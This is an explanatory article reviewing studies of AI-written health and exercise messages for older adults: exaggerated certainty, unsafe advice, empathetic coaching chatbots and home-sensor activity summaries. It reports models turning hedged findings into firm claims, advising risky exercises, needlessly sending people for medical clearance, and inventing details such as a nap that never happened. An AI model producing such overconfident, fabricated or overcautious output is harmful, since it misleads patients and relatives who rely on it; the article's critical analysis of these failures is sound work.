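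All three models also wrote at too high a reading level. The median was about grade 10.9, equivalent to the later years of American high school, while the recommended level for patients is grade 6 to 8. The Flesch-Kincaid formula behind this figure uses only the length of sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

With 15 words per sentence, a text at grade 10.9 averages about 1.75 syllables per word. Shortening sentences alone would lower the text to grade 7 only if they averaged five words. Replacing long words works better, because an average of 1.42 syllables per word would reach grade 7 at the same sentence length. Some long words are hard to avoid, such as "osteoporosis", which has six syllables, but a patient who has the condition probably knows the word.

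The physicians still gave ChatGPT's messages full marks for clarity. They may have been right, since the formula doesn't measure how well a text is organised. But physicians are poor substitutes for readers who left school at 14, and Bayala and colleagues call the complete absence of older adults a critical limitation.

### From "may" to "will"

A message can overstate a benefit without inventing anything, most simply by dropping a word such as "may". The consensus has a footnote marking the kinds of exercise that improve an illness, or act on its supposed causes, but that no study has yet shown to prevent it. For venous insufficiency, in which blood pools in the legs, the footnote applies to both recommended kinds of exercise. Yet Bayala and colleagues' example prompt asks for a message about venous insufficiency that focuses on prevention. Prevention can also mean stopping an illness from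 getting worse, which is easier to defend, but a short motivating text has little room to explain the difference.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models change the certainty of a statement when they rewrite it. Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model, whose judgements had been checked against those of 129 people, then judged which version sounded more certain. When asked to rewrite a finding as newspaper copy, the models changed its certainty in 44% to 75% of cases. Across the scientific and medical tasks, most models made claims sound more certain at least 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them sound less certain.

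Larger models still had this problem, but at different rates. Gemini 3.5 Flash made the claim firmer in 50% of its newspaper rewrites and Claude Opus 4.7 in 32%. GPT-5.4 did so in only 15%, and weakened the claim about twice as often. Human journalists changed the certainty in 24% of their articles on the findings, although they had more context and other aims.

Belem and colleagues told the model to keep the original certainty, preserve the meaning and add nothing unsupported. Firmer and weaker rewrites then became about equally common, but around 40% still differed from the source. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) reports that explicit instructions were also insufficient for clinical texts. Developers would therefore do better to check each claim against its source before sending it than to rely on prompt instructions.

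Plain language doesn't have to distort how certain a finding is. Four of Belem's five models changed the certainty of radiology findings less often when simplifying them for patients than when paraphrasing them. The word "may" also has little effect on the reading grade. Removing it from a sentence of 15 words and 26 syllables raises the grade slightly, from 10.7 to 10.9, because the remaining words are longer on average.

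None of these tests used motivational texts. Writing an encouraging message is probably more like writing for a newspaper than paraphrasing a radiology report, so the higher rates may be more relevant, but this is a guess.

Models that write from memory have no source sentence to preserve, and their wording is a poor guide to whether they are right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. The models in that study also answered 471 questions that lacked a necessary detail, and they mentioned the gap or stated what they had assumed in only 27 of those answers. The questions were not specifically about health, but Ruth's invented profile had a similar gap, listing knee pain without a diagnosis.

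*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites Jackson and colleagues, who found that models explained probabilities less often when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A frightened patient with a serious illness may therefore learn less about how likely a treatment is to help.

### What a year of balance exercises did

A writer can also exaggerate numerical results by promising one person the average benefit seen in a group, or by crediting a single session with the effect of a long programme. Personal details make the first mistake easier, and perhaps more persuasive, because a message addressed to Ruth will use the word "you".

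*Effectiveness of the Safe Step Digital Exercise Program to Prevent Falls* (Pettersson, Lundin-Olsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Safe Step, the Swedish exercise app that came out of the workshops with the "lazy bones" message. The trial enrolled 1,628 people aged 70 and over who had fallen or felt their balance decline in the past year. Half, chosen at random, got the app and monthly educational videos, and the others got only the videos. The app group was supposed to do strength and balance exercises for at least 30 minutes, three times a week, for a year.

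During that year, 53% of the app group fell at least once, compared with 59.6% of the video group. The absolute reduction is 6.6 percentage points. The relative reduction is 11%, which is 6.6 divided by 59.6. Both figures are correct, but 11% makes the app sound more effective, especially to a reader who doesn't know that it is a share of the video group's risk.

Out of 100 people like these, about 60 would fall at least once during the year with only the videos, and about 53 with the app as well. If the app itself causes no falls, it prevents about seven people from falling, while 40 would not have fallen anyway and 53 fall despite having it. About 15 people therefore need to receive the app for one fewer person to fall that year, and nobody can tell in advance who that person will be.

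The result is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the relative reduction is 1% to 20%, or about 0.6 to 12 percentage points. The total number of falls, the trial's main outcome, did not differ significantly, with 2.21 per person per year with the app and 2.41 without.

A fair message based on this trial might be: "Regular strength and balance practice over several months may lower your chance of a fall." The invented messages below overstate the evidence.

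| Text | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Balance exercises will prevent falls. | More than half of the app group fell. |
| You will be 11% less likely to fall this year. | The figure is a group average with a wide margin of error. |
| Five minutes of balance practice today will keep you on your feet. | The trial tested a year's access to a programme. |
| A short walk today cuts your risk of falling by a quarter. | The figure comes from longer programmes, and mostly from other exercises. |

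The "quarter" in the last text is a real figure. *Evidence on physical activity and falls prevention for people aged 65+ years*, a review for the World Health Organization's guidelines, found with high certainty that well-designed exercise programmes reduce the rate of falls by about 25%. But the type of exercise matters. According to *Exercise to Prevent and Manage Frailty and Fragility Fractures*, a 2020 Cochrane review found a 24% reduction from balance and functional exercises and too little evidence to judge walking. Both percentages are based on all falls, including repeated falls by the same person, so they aren't interchangeable with Safe Step's 11%.

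The 11% could be too low for someone who follows the whole programme. Thirteen per cent of the app group never downloaded the app, and the share of questionnaire respondents who reported 90 minutes of exercise a week never exceeded 13.4%. The trial measured the effect of offering people an app, which may be smaller than the effect of exercising as instructed. But the people who kept going may have been healthier to begin with, so their results would not give Ruth a reliable personal figure either.

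### True but dangerous

Overstating a benefit and giving unsafe advice are different faults. "Walking is good for your heart" is true, but it is bad advice for a woman who can barely get out of a chair and has fallen twice this month. Izquierdo and colleagues warn that aerobic training alone has increased falls and fractures in some studies. They recommend that very frail people first build the strength to stand up, then balance, and only then the endurance to walk. A text telling a fit man that ten squats will make him feel 20 again overstates the benefit but is unlikely to hurt him.

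Exaggerated promises and missing safety warnings also need different fixes. A developer can correct an exaggerated promise by checking the research and changing "will" to "may", but that doesn't make a walk safer for someone who is unsteady. The developer has to know something about the reader to choose the right warning, such as one about falls.

*The AI recommendation paradox* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of exercise advice from language models, published up to June 2025, and identified safety flaws in the advice in 14 of them (58%). That percentage is a share of studies, not of messages. The review also defined unsafe advice broadly, to include leaving out a health check before exercise as well as recommending something harmful.

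Some examples are still alarming. Akrimi and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o for an exercise plan for an invented patient with diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the blood vessels at the back of the eye. The plan included heavy lifting and rapid head movements but did not warn that these could contribute to a detached retina. Dergaa and colleagues reported that GPT-4 often suggested exercises such as heavy deadlifts to people with a history of slipped discs, without explaining how to adapt them.

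Models also made the opposite mistake. When Zaleski and colleagues checked ChatGPT's exercise advice for 26 groups of patients, 53% of the inaccuracies involved telling people to get medical clearance they didn't need. Someone who has to wait weeks for an appointment may never start exercising, and Izquierdo and colleagues consider long-term exercise safer for older people than staying inactive. A warning such as "ask your doctor first" is therefore useful for Ruth's undiagnosed knee pain but a poor default.

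The review's evidence on whether AI plans work is weaker than its abstract suggests. The abstract states that AI plans were inferior in five of six comparisons with human experts, but the review's results table shows only three such comparisons. The experts did better in all three. In two other trials, the AI plan did better than ordinary physical education or no programme, and the sixth compared two versions of an AI coach. None of the six was a trial in older people. When written plans were assessed without being tried out, models sometimes did better than professionals. In one evaluation, experts preferred GPT-4's plans for people with old injuries to those written by personal trainers.

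He and colleagues propose a traffic-light system for deciding who may use chatbot exercise advice. Healthy adults without symptoms can use it for ideas. People over 65 with mild functional limitations fall in the amber group, and a qualified professional must review and approve every plan for them. This review would be workable for a monthly exercise plan but hard for a service that writes each person a new text every morning.

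### Feeling good and wanting to exercise

If physicians can't read every text, older readers might be the last people who could catch exaggeration. An experiment from before chatbots gives some reason to doubt that they would. Liu, Shuster and colleagues (2019), in *Doing What Makes You Happy*, recruited 106 people aged 60 to 86 and 132 aged 19 to 39 online. Each participant read 48 messages about exercise. Some were gain-framed, which described the benefits of exercising ("Frequent exercising can lead to good respiratory functions"), and others were loss-framed, which described the harm of not exercising.

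Participants rated half of the messages on how the messages made them feel and the other half on how effectively they motivated them to exercise. Both age groups rated gain-framed messages as more effective than loss-framed ones, with averages of 1.20 and 0.56 on a scale from -3 to +3. Liu and colleagues then compared each message's average ratings for feeling and effectiveness. Among older adults, gain-framed messages that felt better also tended to be rated more effective, with a correlation of 0.65. The correlation among younger adults was 0.37. Loss-framed messages tended to be rated more effective when they felt worse, and this link was stronger among younger adults.

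The difference between the age groups is less certain than the overall pattern. Liu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03 for gain-framed messages, but they used a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The correlation also doesn't show that good feelings made the messages seem effective. A message about staying independent might score well on both measures because independence matters to people.

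The results suggest that a high motivation score can't replace a fact check, because a pleasant promise could earn one whether or not it is true. They don't show that older adults are worse at spotting exaggeration, since nobody in the experiment judged whether a message was true, and the researchers did not compare honest messages with inflated ones. Their example even includes the cautious word "can".

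## A coaching chatbot tested with and without empathy

Liu and colleagues asked older adults how motivating they found pleasant messages, but not whether they exercised afterwards. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, asked for both step counts and opinions. Over six weeks, they gave the same people three versions of a coaching chatbot with different amounts of empathy. Average steps and opinions of the coach did not differ significantly between the versions, but people maintained their intention to follow its advice better with the most empathetic one.

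The analysis covers only 13 people, the oldest aged 32, so it can't show how a 75-year-old would respond. The paper is still useful because it explains how the coach works in enough detail to show how a program designed to sound kind can end up telling people what they feel.

### Three versions of one coach

The coach ran on WhatsApp, and all three versions used GPT-4o. In the first session it asked about the participant's habits, obstacles and reasons for wanting to be more active, then helped them make a plan. It followed motivational interviewing, a counselling method that uses open questions and reflection to draw out a person's own reasons for change. Every two days after that, a text message reminded the participant to check in. The coach then asked how they had been, whether they had done the planned activity and how they had felt while doing it. Finally, it asked them to rate their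 stress and offered a short stress-relief exercise to anyone who needed one.

The non-empathetic version had instructions not to express empathy. The standard version's prompt listed "Express Empathy" as a principle without explaining how. The empathetic version had extra software for the check-ins. A smaller model checked each message from the participant for "empathy opportunities", such as a worry, a complaint or a self-criticism. The software then picked one or two kinds of reply at random, favouring those that health professionals had used most often in an earlier study by Rey Velasco and colleagues, and added instructions for them to the prompt. Someone who wrote "I could have done better" might get praise for what they had done, or reassurance that such weeks are normal.

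Participants used each of the three versions for a week, then repeated the cycle. Comparing each participant with themselves helps in a small sample, but using one version can affect how they rate the next.

Li and colleagues recruited inactive people who wanted to be more active, partly by emailing computer science students. Thirty-three people started, and the team analysed data from 13 of them, ten women and three men aged 19 to 32. Beforehand, participants rated their preferred coaching style on a scale from 1 (more direct) to 5 (more empathetic). Six of the 13 answered 1 or 2, two answered 4 and nobody answered 5.

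### Six weeks of check-ins

Participants reported their steps after each conversation. They used a 1-to-5 scale to rate their intention to follow the advice, their confidence that they could follow it, and its usefulness. They also rated the coach's character once a week.

| | Non-empathetic | Standard | Empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Intention to follow the advice | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
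| Confidence in following it | 4.22 | 4.26 | 4.13 |
| Usefulness of the advice | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |
| Change in steps within a week | −96 | +82 | +99 |
| Change in intention within a week | −0.25 | −0.13 | +0.15 |
| Coach seemed sincere | 4.55 | 4.93 | 5.04 |
| Coach seemed empathetic | 4.62 | 4.79 | 4.96 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The larger increase in steps with more empathy, mentioned in the paper's abstract, is based on the weekly changes, which are very noisy. Across the whole study, steps rose by about 69 for each day a person took part, whichever version they were using. That should add around 400 steps within a typical week, yet the average weekly change was below 100 for every version.

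The empathetic version did better than the non-empathetic one in the analysis of trends. Its daily trend in intention to follow the advice was 0.011 points higher (p = 0.031), which adds up to less than half a point over the full six weeks. Its trend in confidence was also better (p = 0.047). The abstract calls this "faster improvement", which is generous for intention, because the same analysis showed intention falling over time. The empathetic coach seems mainly to have slowed or prevented that fall. Neither result would pass a simple correction for testing two outcomes, which requires p-values below 0.025.

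The check-ins may have contributed more to the general rise in steps than their tone did. One participant felt "pressured to do something because it will ask me again". But the study had no group without a coach, and people who stay in an exercise study for six weeks may be those who would have walked more anyway.

Eighteen people did not complete the six weeks. Nine had their last conversation with the non-empathetic version, six with the standard one and three with the empathetic one. This pattern would be consistent with empathy keeping people engaged, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five if people were equally likely to drop out after using any of the three versions.

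Many participants did not notice that the coach's tone had changed, but the difference was real. The researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, score 237 conversations for empathy, and the non-empathetic version scored clearly lower. The standard and empathetic versions did not differ significantly, so the extra software added little that Gemini could detect. Li and colleagues suggest that warmth influenced people without their noticing. That is plausible, but the data provide only weak evidence of any effect. The empathetic version also tended to prolong conversations, so any benefit could have come from the extra attention.

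In interviews, one participant liked the more empathetic coach on ordinary days but found its reflective questions overwhelming when she was very stressed. Another said it showed "that it was actually listening", but he had also hesitated to criticise the relaxation exercises for fear that the bot would be mad at him. If people hold back for that reason, a warm coach may get fewer corrections when it is wrong.

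The only participant over 65 was a 66-year-old woman in the pilot study, and she got the non-empathetic version.

### Reflecting, asking and asserting

A coach can reflect a feeling the person has stated, ask about a feeling, or assert one the person never reported. What the person has already said determines which of these a reply does. The replies below are invented examples for Ruth, the 74-year-old with the bad knee.

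| What Ruth has told the coach | Reply | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|
| She gardened for ten minutes and was fed up at having to stop | "You were fed up that you had to stop so soon." | Reflects a stated feeling |
| She gardened for ten minutes | "How did you feel about your ten minutes in the garden?" | Asks about a feeling |
| She gardened for ten minutes | "You must be disappointed that you only managed ten minutes." | Asserts a feeling |

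Reflecting back what Ruth said is safe if the coach has understood her, but doing it too often sounds like parroting. A question makes no claim about her feelings, but she has to answer it. The assertion about how she feels may be right, but it may also be badly wrong, because she managed only five minutes last week and is now delighted.

The instructions for the empathetic coach include the example "You seemed concerned when I mentioned diabetes". This is a tentative guess, between asking how the person feels and asserting it, and it invites them to confirm or correct it. The approach works only if the person can reply and feels free to disagree.

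A sample conversation in the paper shows how easily a warm prompt can lead a chatbot to assume how a user feels. The user had told the coach where they lived, and part of its reply was "Living in the heart of New York City must be exciting". The user had not said it was exciting, and had just named naps and random YouTube videos as ways to recharge. The remark is probably harmless here, but it could seem insensitive to a widow of 80 who had moved to the city to be near a hospital.

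The prompt for that conversation asked for empathy throughout, and Li and colleagues describe the empathetic version as designed to express it in every utterance. People state their feelings much less often than that. When someone writes "I walked to the shop", a model that has to sound empathetic must either ask how they felt or assume a feeling they haven't mentioned. The check-in prompt allowed only one question at a time and had its own list to get through, so it was easier for the model to express warmth in a statement. Models also have plenty of examples of encouraging prose to follow.

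The health professionals whose replies guided the software also seldom asked patients about their feelings. When a patient's sentence only hinted at a negative feeling, the recorded replies included nine expressions of understanding, three tentative guesses at the feeling and one direct question about it. Most of the rest were praise, reassurance or offers to go over the plan.

Hints are also easy to misread. The paper's table of definitions gives the example of a person who writes that they are retiring and will be 66 in February, and labels this as a hint that they are anxious or sad. Many people look forward to retirement, and a program that treats it as bad news will offer some of them baffling sympathy, though this writer may well have been worried, and the rest of the message may have made that clear. The classifier, the smaller model that looks for such hints, made three guesses about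 each sentence, and in about 15% of cases all three were wrong.

A wrong guess can also persist. The coach summarised each conversation in bullet points and used them to start later conversations. One participant told it that an ankle injury had healed and should no longer count as an obstacle, but the system did not update its record. If the coach assumed a user felt a certain way and nobody corrected it, that assumption could stay in the record too.

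One-way messages carry the greatest risk. A chatbot can wait for a reply, but a scheduled text has no new statement from the recipient to reflect, and any question it includes may go unanswered. Prompting the model for emotional warmth in such a text makes it more likely to guess at the recipient's feelings, as in "you must be so proud".

### When older people want facts

In *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*, Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2026) asked 23 people aged 65 to 78 how an assistant in the home should explain its reminders and alerts. Eleven couples and one woman on her own took part. Twelve of the 23 people had mild cognitive impairment, a noticeable decline in memory or thinking that is less severe than dementia.

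In sessions of about 90 minutes, the researchers showed couples storyboards about a robot called Rosey. Each couple chose one routine reminder and one emergency that seemed relevant to them, then discussed and rated four explanations for each. For example, when Rosey reminded someone to stretch, the explanation could be that they had mentioned feeling sore the day before, that their watch showed an hour on the couch, that they had not moved around all morning, or that Rosey was 85% confident it was a good time.

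Explanations that recalled an earlier conversation received the largest share of the positive ratings for routine reminders, while explanations based on current sensor readings received the largest share for emergencies. Confidence scores received the smallest share in both cases. One woman wanted to know what Rosey's 92% confidence score was based on.

Participants welcomed warmth when nothing was at stake. One woman compared the explanation that referred to an earlier conversation to "a motherly figure" and meant it as praise. In an emergency, they wanted to know what was happening and what to do. One man said he would be pretty mad "if she's too sweet to me when my kitchen may be on fire".

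How people wanted a chatbot to talk depended on their mood as well as on danger. The man whose remark supplied the paper's title wanted Rosey to talk like a person when he'd had a hard day and get to the point when he was fine. The younger woman in the coaching experiment felt almost the opposite, because empathetic questions became too much for her when she was stressed. She had used a real chatbot for weeks and he was imagining one, so his preference might change with experience. People may also differ in how much empathy they want under stress.

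A kind tone could also hurt. One woman's husband had left the stove on, and his forgetfulness was affecting his sense of himself. She thought that repeated, overly polite warnings might make him feel worse, because people hate to think of themselves as frail and in need of care. A very gentle tone can imply that he is frail even if Rosey says nothing false about him.

Rosey's line about sore muscles meets the test for a stated feeling because, in the story, the person had said they felt sore and that stretching gave them energy. For a less certain case, such as a watch showing a high heart rate, a participant in another session suggested that Rosey could mention that the watch had been wrong before and ask whether the person felt okay.

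The storyboards don't show how much of the appeal of remembered conversations came from the memory and how much from the tone. The explanation about soreness ended with a wish for the person to feel good, while the one about the watch only stated a fact.

### Polite wording, same facts

In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) tested tone and evidence separately in an experiment with 140 Americans. Their average age was 66.3 (standard deviation 4.8), so many were probably under 65. Participants watched and listened to 16 short scenes in which a voice assistant called Robin gave an older man, Arthur, a reminder or an alert and then explained why. Robin cited either something Arthur had said before or a current sensor reading, and each participant rated both kinds of evidence for both reminders and alerts.

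The researchers randomly assigned 35 people to each of four styles, in which Robin was warm, blunt, lively or terse. Robin's synthetic voice and the facts it gave were the same in every style. In a scene about taking out the rubbish, warm Robin "thought a reminder now might be helpful", while blunt Robin told Arthur to "take it out now".

Participants rated the warm style moderately higher than the blunt one for empathy, likeability, trust, intention to adopt, reliance and satisfaction with the explanation. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one from the warm group would like Robin more about 69% of the time, counting ties as half. Warmth did not make Robin seem more intelligent. Ratings of the lively and terse styles did not differ overall.

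Robin scored higher on five of the seven measures, including trust and perceived intelligence, when it cited sensor evidence rather than remembered conversations, but the differences were small, such as 0.10 points out of 5 for trust. Sensor evidence was especially helpful in emergencies. It also raised the trust score of the terse version of Robin by 0.31, while the lively version's score hardly changed. A designer who wants a brief, matter-of-fact assistant can therefore recover some trust by having it cite evidence that people could check.

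This is good evidence that an assistant's manner matters to people in their sixties, at least for first impressions. But the experiment compared warm with blunt and had no neutral style, so the gap may partly reflect dislike of an assistant that gives orders. The warmth in the paper's examples comes from softened suggestions and polite phrasing, with no mention of Arthur's feelings, so a designer can use the same style without knowing the reader's mood. Participants rated what Robin told somebody else, and the experiment didn't measure whether they would act on a reminder of their own.

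### A companion that doesn't pretend

Emotional language can also make a machine seem more like a person. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) suggests that older people dislike this. The article reports on "Factors influencing older adults' intention to use social chatbots", a study in *Innovation in Aging* whose findings are narrower than the headline.

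The Singapore University of Technology and Design tested Ami Chat, a talking chatbot built for older Singaporeans, with 140 people aged 60 to 89, according to its Asia Research News release, *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’*. Each person had one session, then answered questions about the chatbot and whether they would use one like it in daily life. Factors already known to influence technology adoption, such as ease of use and health, explained 26% of the variation in their intentions. Three perceptions of the chatbot explained another 27%: how genuine it seemed, how human it seemed, and how much talking to it felt like talking to a friend.

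Among people who felt equally close to Ami Chat, those who saw it as more human-like reported a lower intention to use it. According to Asia Research News, this link appeared only "once the closeness of the interaction was accounted for". Asian Scientist left that condition out.

The same laboratory had reported a similar pattern in a smaller study, *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* (Sou, Lau and colleagues, 2025), in which 32 people aged 66 to 85 talked to Ami Chat for about 20 minutes. In the analysis of intention to use the chatbot, interaction quality had a coefficient of 1.30 and human-likeness had one of −0.65. If these coefficients are standardised, the value above 1 suggests that the two perceptions were strongly correlated. People who enjoyed the conversation probably also found the chatbot more human. Human-likeness could then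 have a negative coefficient even if, on its own, it was associated with a higher intention to use the chatbot.

Neither study let participants choose between a more human and a less human companion. Everyone in the larger study used the same human-like chatbot, which had the cartoon face of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman and spoke in short, colloquial phrases. An experiment by Rüth and Eifler (2026), not specific to older adults, did vary how human social chatbots looked, and the more human-like ones got slightly higher intention ratings. The Singapore results support building a chatbot that responds well and is open about being a machine, but they don't show that older people prefer a less human one.

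They also leave open what "human-like" meant to the participants. A chatbot can sound friendly by asking Ruth how her knee is today, but if it tells her it knows how hard bad knees are, it is claiming an experience it can't have had.

### Sympathy nobody asked for

Warmth may matter because a coach can help people only if they keep using it. They may tell a friendly coach more about what stops them exercising, and be more likely to return to it after a bad week. The dropout figures and the ratings of warm Robin both lend some support to this. Li and colleagues also cite earlier conversational programs with empathic behaviour that increased walking among older adults in the short term, although such studies seldom tested empathy separately from the programs' other features.

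The objection to unrequested emotional language is that it presumes to tell people how they feel, which they know better than the sender does. With older readers, the sender's guess may also rely on stereotypes, such as that retirement is sad, living alone is lonely or a ten-minute walk is a major achievement. Even a correct guess can be unwelcome, because a lonely person may not want to discuss her loneliness with an exercise app.

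An assistant can probably get the benefits of warmth without taking that risk. The warm version of Robin got its better ratings with polite suggestions, and participants in the Rosey sessions liked an assistant that remembered what they had told it. A coaching chatbot can do both and ask about feelings when there is time for the user to answer, while a one-way text can be friendly without mentioning feelings.

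No published study seems to have tested assumed feelings directly in people over 65. The closest is a 2023 French experiment by Chauvin and colleagues, which Li and colleagues summarise. Older adults had one session with a virtual coach that used motivational interviewing in either a more or a less directive way. They found the less directive coach more empathetic, and it improved their motivation and their confidence in overcoming obstacles, measured a week later. But all versions of the coach expressed empathy, and they differed in who steered the conversation.

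A direct test would have older people use versions of the same coach that repeat back the feelings they express, ask how they feel, or tell them how they feel. The last version would have to be wrong some of the time. The test should also record how often people correct the coach, since someone who politely lets a mistake pass may still give it a good rating.

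## Home-sensor summaries that reported a nap that never happened

Li, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, studied a system that sent an 81-year-old woman and her son a daily summary of her activities for three months. A language model wrote the summaries from data collected in her home and by her watch. One summary in July included an afternoon nap, although she had spent that time at the doctor's.

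The case study followed only this pair. The woman was healthy and independent, and lived alone with her dog in a community for older people in the southeastern United States. Her 51-year-old son lived about 20 minutes away and usually phoned on Sundays. The team had also interviewed 12 relatives of older people and two older adults, but those 14 read sample summaries of a stranger's days.

### From motion sensors to a daily summary

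The team installed 33 sensors in the woman's apartment. Seventeen detected motion, 12 detected the opening of things like doors, drawers and the fridge, and four detected power use by the television, microwave, stove and a bedside lamp. A smartwatch recorded her steps, heart rate and breathing. None of these devices can detect a nap directly, so the system had to infer one from clues such as a still wrist and no activity in the apartment.

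Software turned each reading into a short sentence, such as one saying which room's motion sensor had gone off and when. The team then sent questions about her activity and health to GLOSS, a group of cooperating language-model programs described in *GLOSS* (Choube, Le and colleagues, 2025). GLOSS chose the relevant data, wrote code to retrieve them and produced the text with GPT-4o mini.

A researcher checked each of the first 80 summaries before release. The woman then had about an hour to remove sentences or block the whole summary before the system sent it to her son. The system delivered summaries on 90 of 93 days. The researchers interviewed mother and son separately every week or two for six weeks, then about once a month, and revised the prompt based on what they heard.

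### How the nap got in

The false report of a nap was a side effect of an earlier fix. At the first check-in, the woman complained that the summaries made it look as if she did "absolutely nothing". When she and the researchers reviewed several days together, they found only one factual error, about whether she had gone back to sleep early one morning. The rest was accurate but uneven, because the kitchen was full of sensors while a walk with the dog registered only as steps and some activity at the front door. The team told the model always to mention when she left or returned, and added the community's calendar of events because her son found the summaries repetitive.

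At the second check-in, she pointed out that the summaries still missed some of her three daily dog walks. The team therefore gave the model a fuller account of her routine and told it to match each activity to "the most plausible sensor signature". This made sense for the dog walks, because if she takes the dog out every day at noon, activity at the front door around then is probably a walk.

But the instruction did not tell the model what to write when nothing matched. On Monday 6 July, the woman was at the doctor's during her usual nap time. Li, Chan and colleagues think the sensors recorded some motion around then, and the model reported it as a nap because one was on her schedule. The summary also mentioned a yoga class that was on the community calendar but which she had not attended. The researchers don't say what caused the motion. It may have been the dog, since the woman later suspected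 it had caused another summary to report falsely that she woke at 4 a.m.

A researcher had approved the summary that reported the nap. The review was meant to catch problems such as clearly irrelevant content, and a made-up afternoon nap would look normal for someone who naps every afternoon.

Models also invent missing details in other tasks. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 made-up people and asked for personalised texts, such as a gift recommendation or a description of the person's apartment. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the person were stereotypes or inventions that the three facts did not support. The rate was 45.1% for GPT-4o mini and still 38.5% for the much newer GPT-5.5. Across the models, it ranged from 27% for gifts to 59% for apartments. Some of the tasks were hard to do without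 inventing details, so rates for sensor summaries may be lower, but asking a model to describe someone's routine from patchy data also encourages it to fill in the gaps.

### Right on 70 days out of 100

Suppose a woman naps on 70 days out of 100, and a system reports a nap every day. It is wrong on the other 30 days, so it misses every departure from her routine. If she starts napping on only 40 days out of 100, the summaries will look the same, but 60 of them will be wrong.

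The system had no evidence for the 70 correct reports either, and her son could have made the same guess without any sensors. Since she did nap on those days, neither she nor her son would notice that the system was guessing.

A system that follows imperfect sensors can do much better than one that follows the routine. Suppose the sensors show a nap-like pattern on 63 of the 70 days with a nap and on 6 of the 30 days without one. The table compares the two systems.

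| Over 100 days | Always reports a nap | Reports a nap only when the sensors suggest one |
|---|---|---|
| Naps correctly reported | 70 | 63 |
| Naps missed | 0 | 7 |
| Naps invented | 30 | 6 |
| Days without a nap correctly noticed | 0 | 24 |
| Total errors | 30 | 13 |

Most missed naps have a harmless cause, such as a visitor or a good book, but a lasting change can matter. *Multidimensional sleep-wake changes and risk of all-cause and cardiovascular disease mortality*, a study of women in their 80s and 90s, associated large increases in napping time with more than double the risk of death. The extra napping may have been a sign of illness rather than a cause of death, but a relative would still want to know about it. A system that writes "she took her usual nap" every day would hide an increase in napping as well as an end to it.

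A guess that an older adult napped is also likely to be right. *Objectively Measured Daytime Napping Patterns and All-Cause Mortality in Older Adults* reports that 99% of 1,338 participants, whose average age was 81, napped at least once during about ten days of monitoring.

AI summaries of home-monitoring data can be easy to read yet omit nearly all abnormal readings. Shukla, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, had models summarise 100 days of home monitoring data from people with dementia and counted how many abnormal readings, such as a heart rate above 90, they mentioned. Models that received the raw data as text mentioned between 0% and 2.1%. The one that mentioned none still scored 4 out of 5 for clarity. Giving the models calculated averages and warning flags raised the figure to as much as 36.7%. Gemini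 2.5 Pro mentioned 45.7% when given graphs, but it was a different and probably stronger model, so the graphs may not account for the whole improvement. The abnormal readings were all vital signs, and the study did not test whether models notice a missed nap.

### Marking each routine as confirmed or not

After a summary reported a nap that never happened, the team kept the woman's routines in the prompt but told the model to show how well the data supported each one. The examples in the table are invented.

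| Sensor evidence for the routine | Instruction to the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible match | Name the routine and give the evidence | She napped after lunch. Her watch recorded about an hour of sleep. |
| Ambiguous | Name the routine with light hedging | She may have napped after lunch, when her watch recorded little movement. |
| Missing or contradictory | Still name the routine, but say which evidence is missing or contradicts it | She usually naps after lunch, but the front door opened at 12:50 and her watch recorded no sleep. |

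The last rule is the most valuable for a relative, because it makes a missed nap informative. Citing the evidence also helps the son judge the claim himself. He had already said it was useful to see whether a statement came from the watch or the home sensors.

The weak point is that the same model decides which rule applies. For example, if it mistakes the dog's movements for a nap, it can report a "plausible match" and cite a real sensor reading as support. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o mini classed 20.1% of its own claims as unsupported, while an independent judge classed 45.1% of them as unsupported.

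Other evidence suggests that such instructions help but aren't enough. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, had three small models explain unusual days in sensor data from college students. Telling the models to stay within the data, point out gaps and separate observation from inference cut an overall score for unsupported interpretation by 37% to 42%, depending on the dataset. The reduction was about 60% for GPT-5-nano but only 6% to 18% for a Qwen model. More background data did not reliably help, and sometimes gave the models more material for a plausible story, much as the yoga calendar did.

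Zhu and colleagues also warn that a hedged claim still needs evidence. "She may have been tired" is a guess if nothing in the data concerns tiredness. The rule for ambiguous cases could produce many sentences like this.

Settling the facts before the model starts writing would be safer. *X-BCD* (Civitarese and Bettini, 2026) does this with data from the homes of 17 people with mild cognitive impairment. Its software looks for lasting changes in behaviour, identifies which routines have stayed the same, shifted, appeared or disappeared, and puts these findings into a fixed template. A language model then explains them to clinicians in ordinary prose. The model could still add unsupported details, but a developer can check its text against the list of findings. The system analyses past data over long periods, so it would need changes to write a summary every morning.

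Li, Chan and colleagues did not count errors before and after their repair, but a few days later the woman wrote that the activity data seemed more accurate. The evidence that the repair worked is even weaker because, for part of the next period, the summaries began at 8 p.m. and left out afternoon naps.

### "I don't know what he gets out of it"

At first, the woman enjoyed looking for mistakes. By July they annoyed her, and she messaged her son that perhaps the summary should just say that mom woke up alive. She was puzzled by her irritation, since the errors had no real effect on her. She told the researchers, "I guess I just need to accept the inaccuracies."

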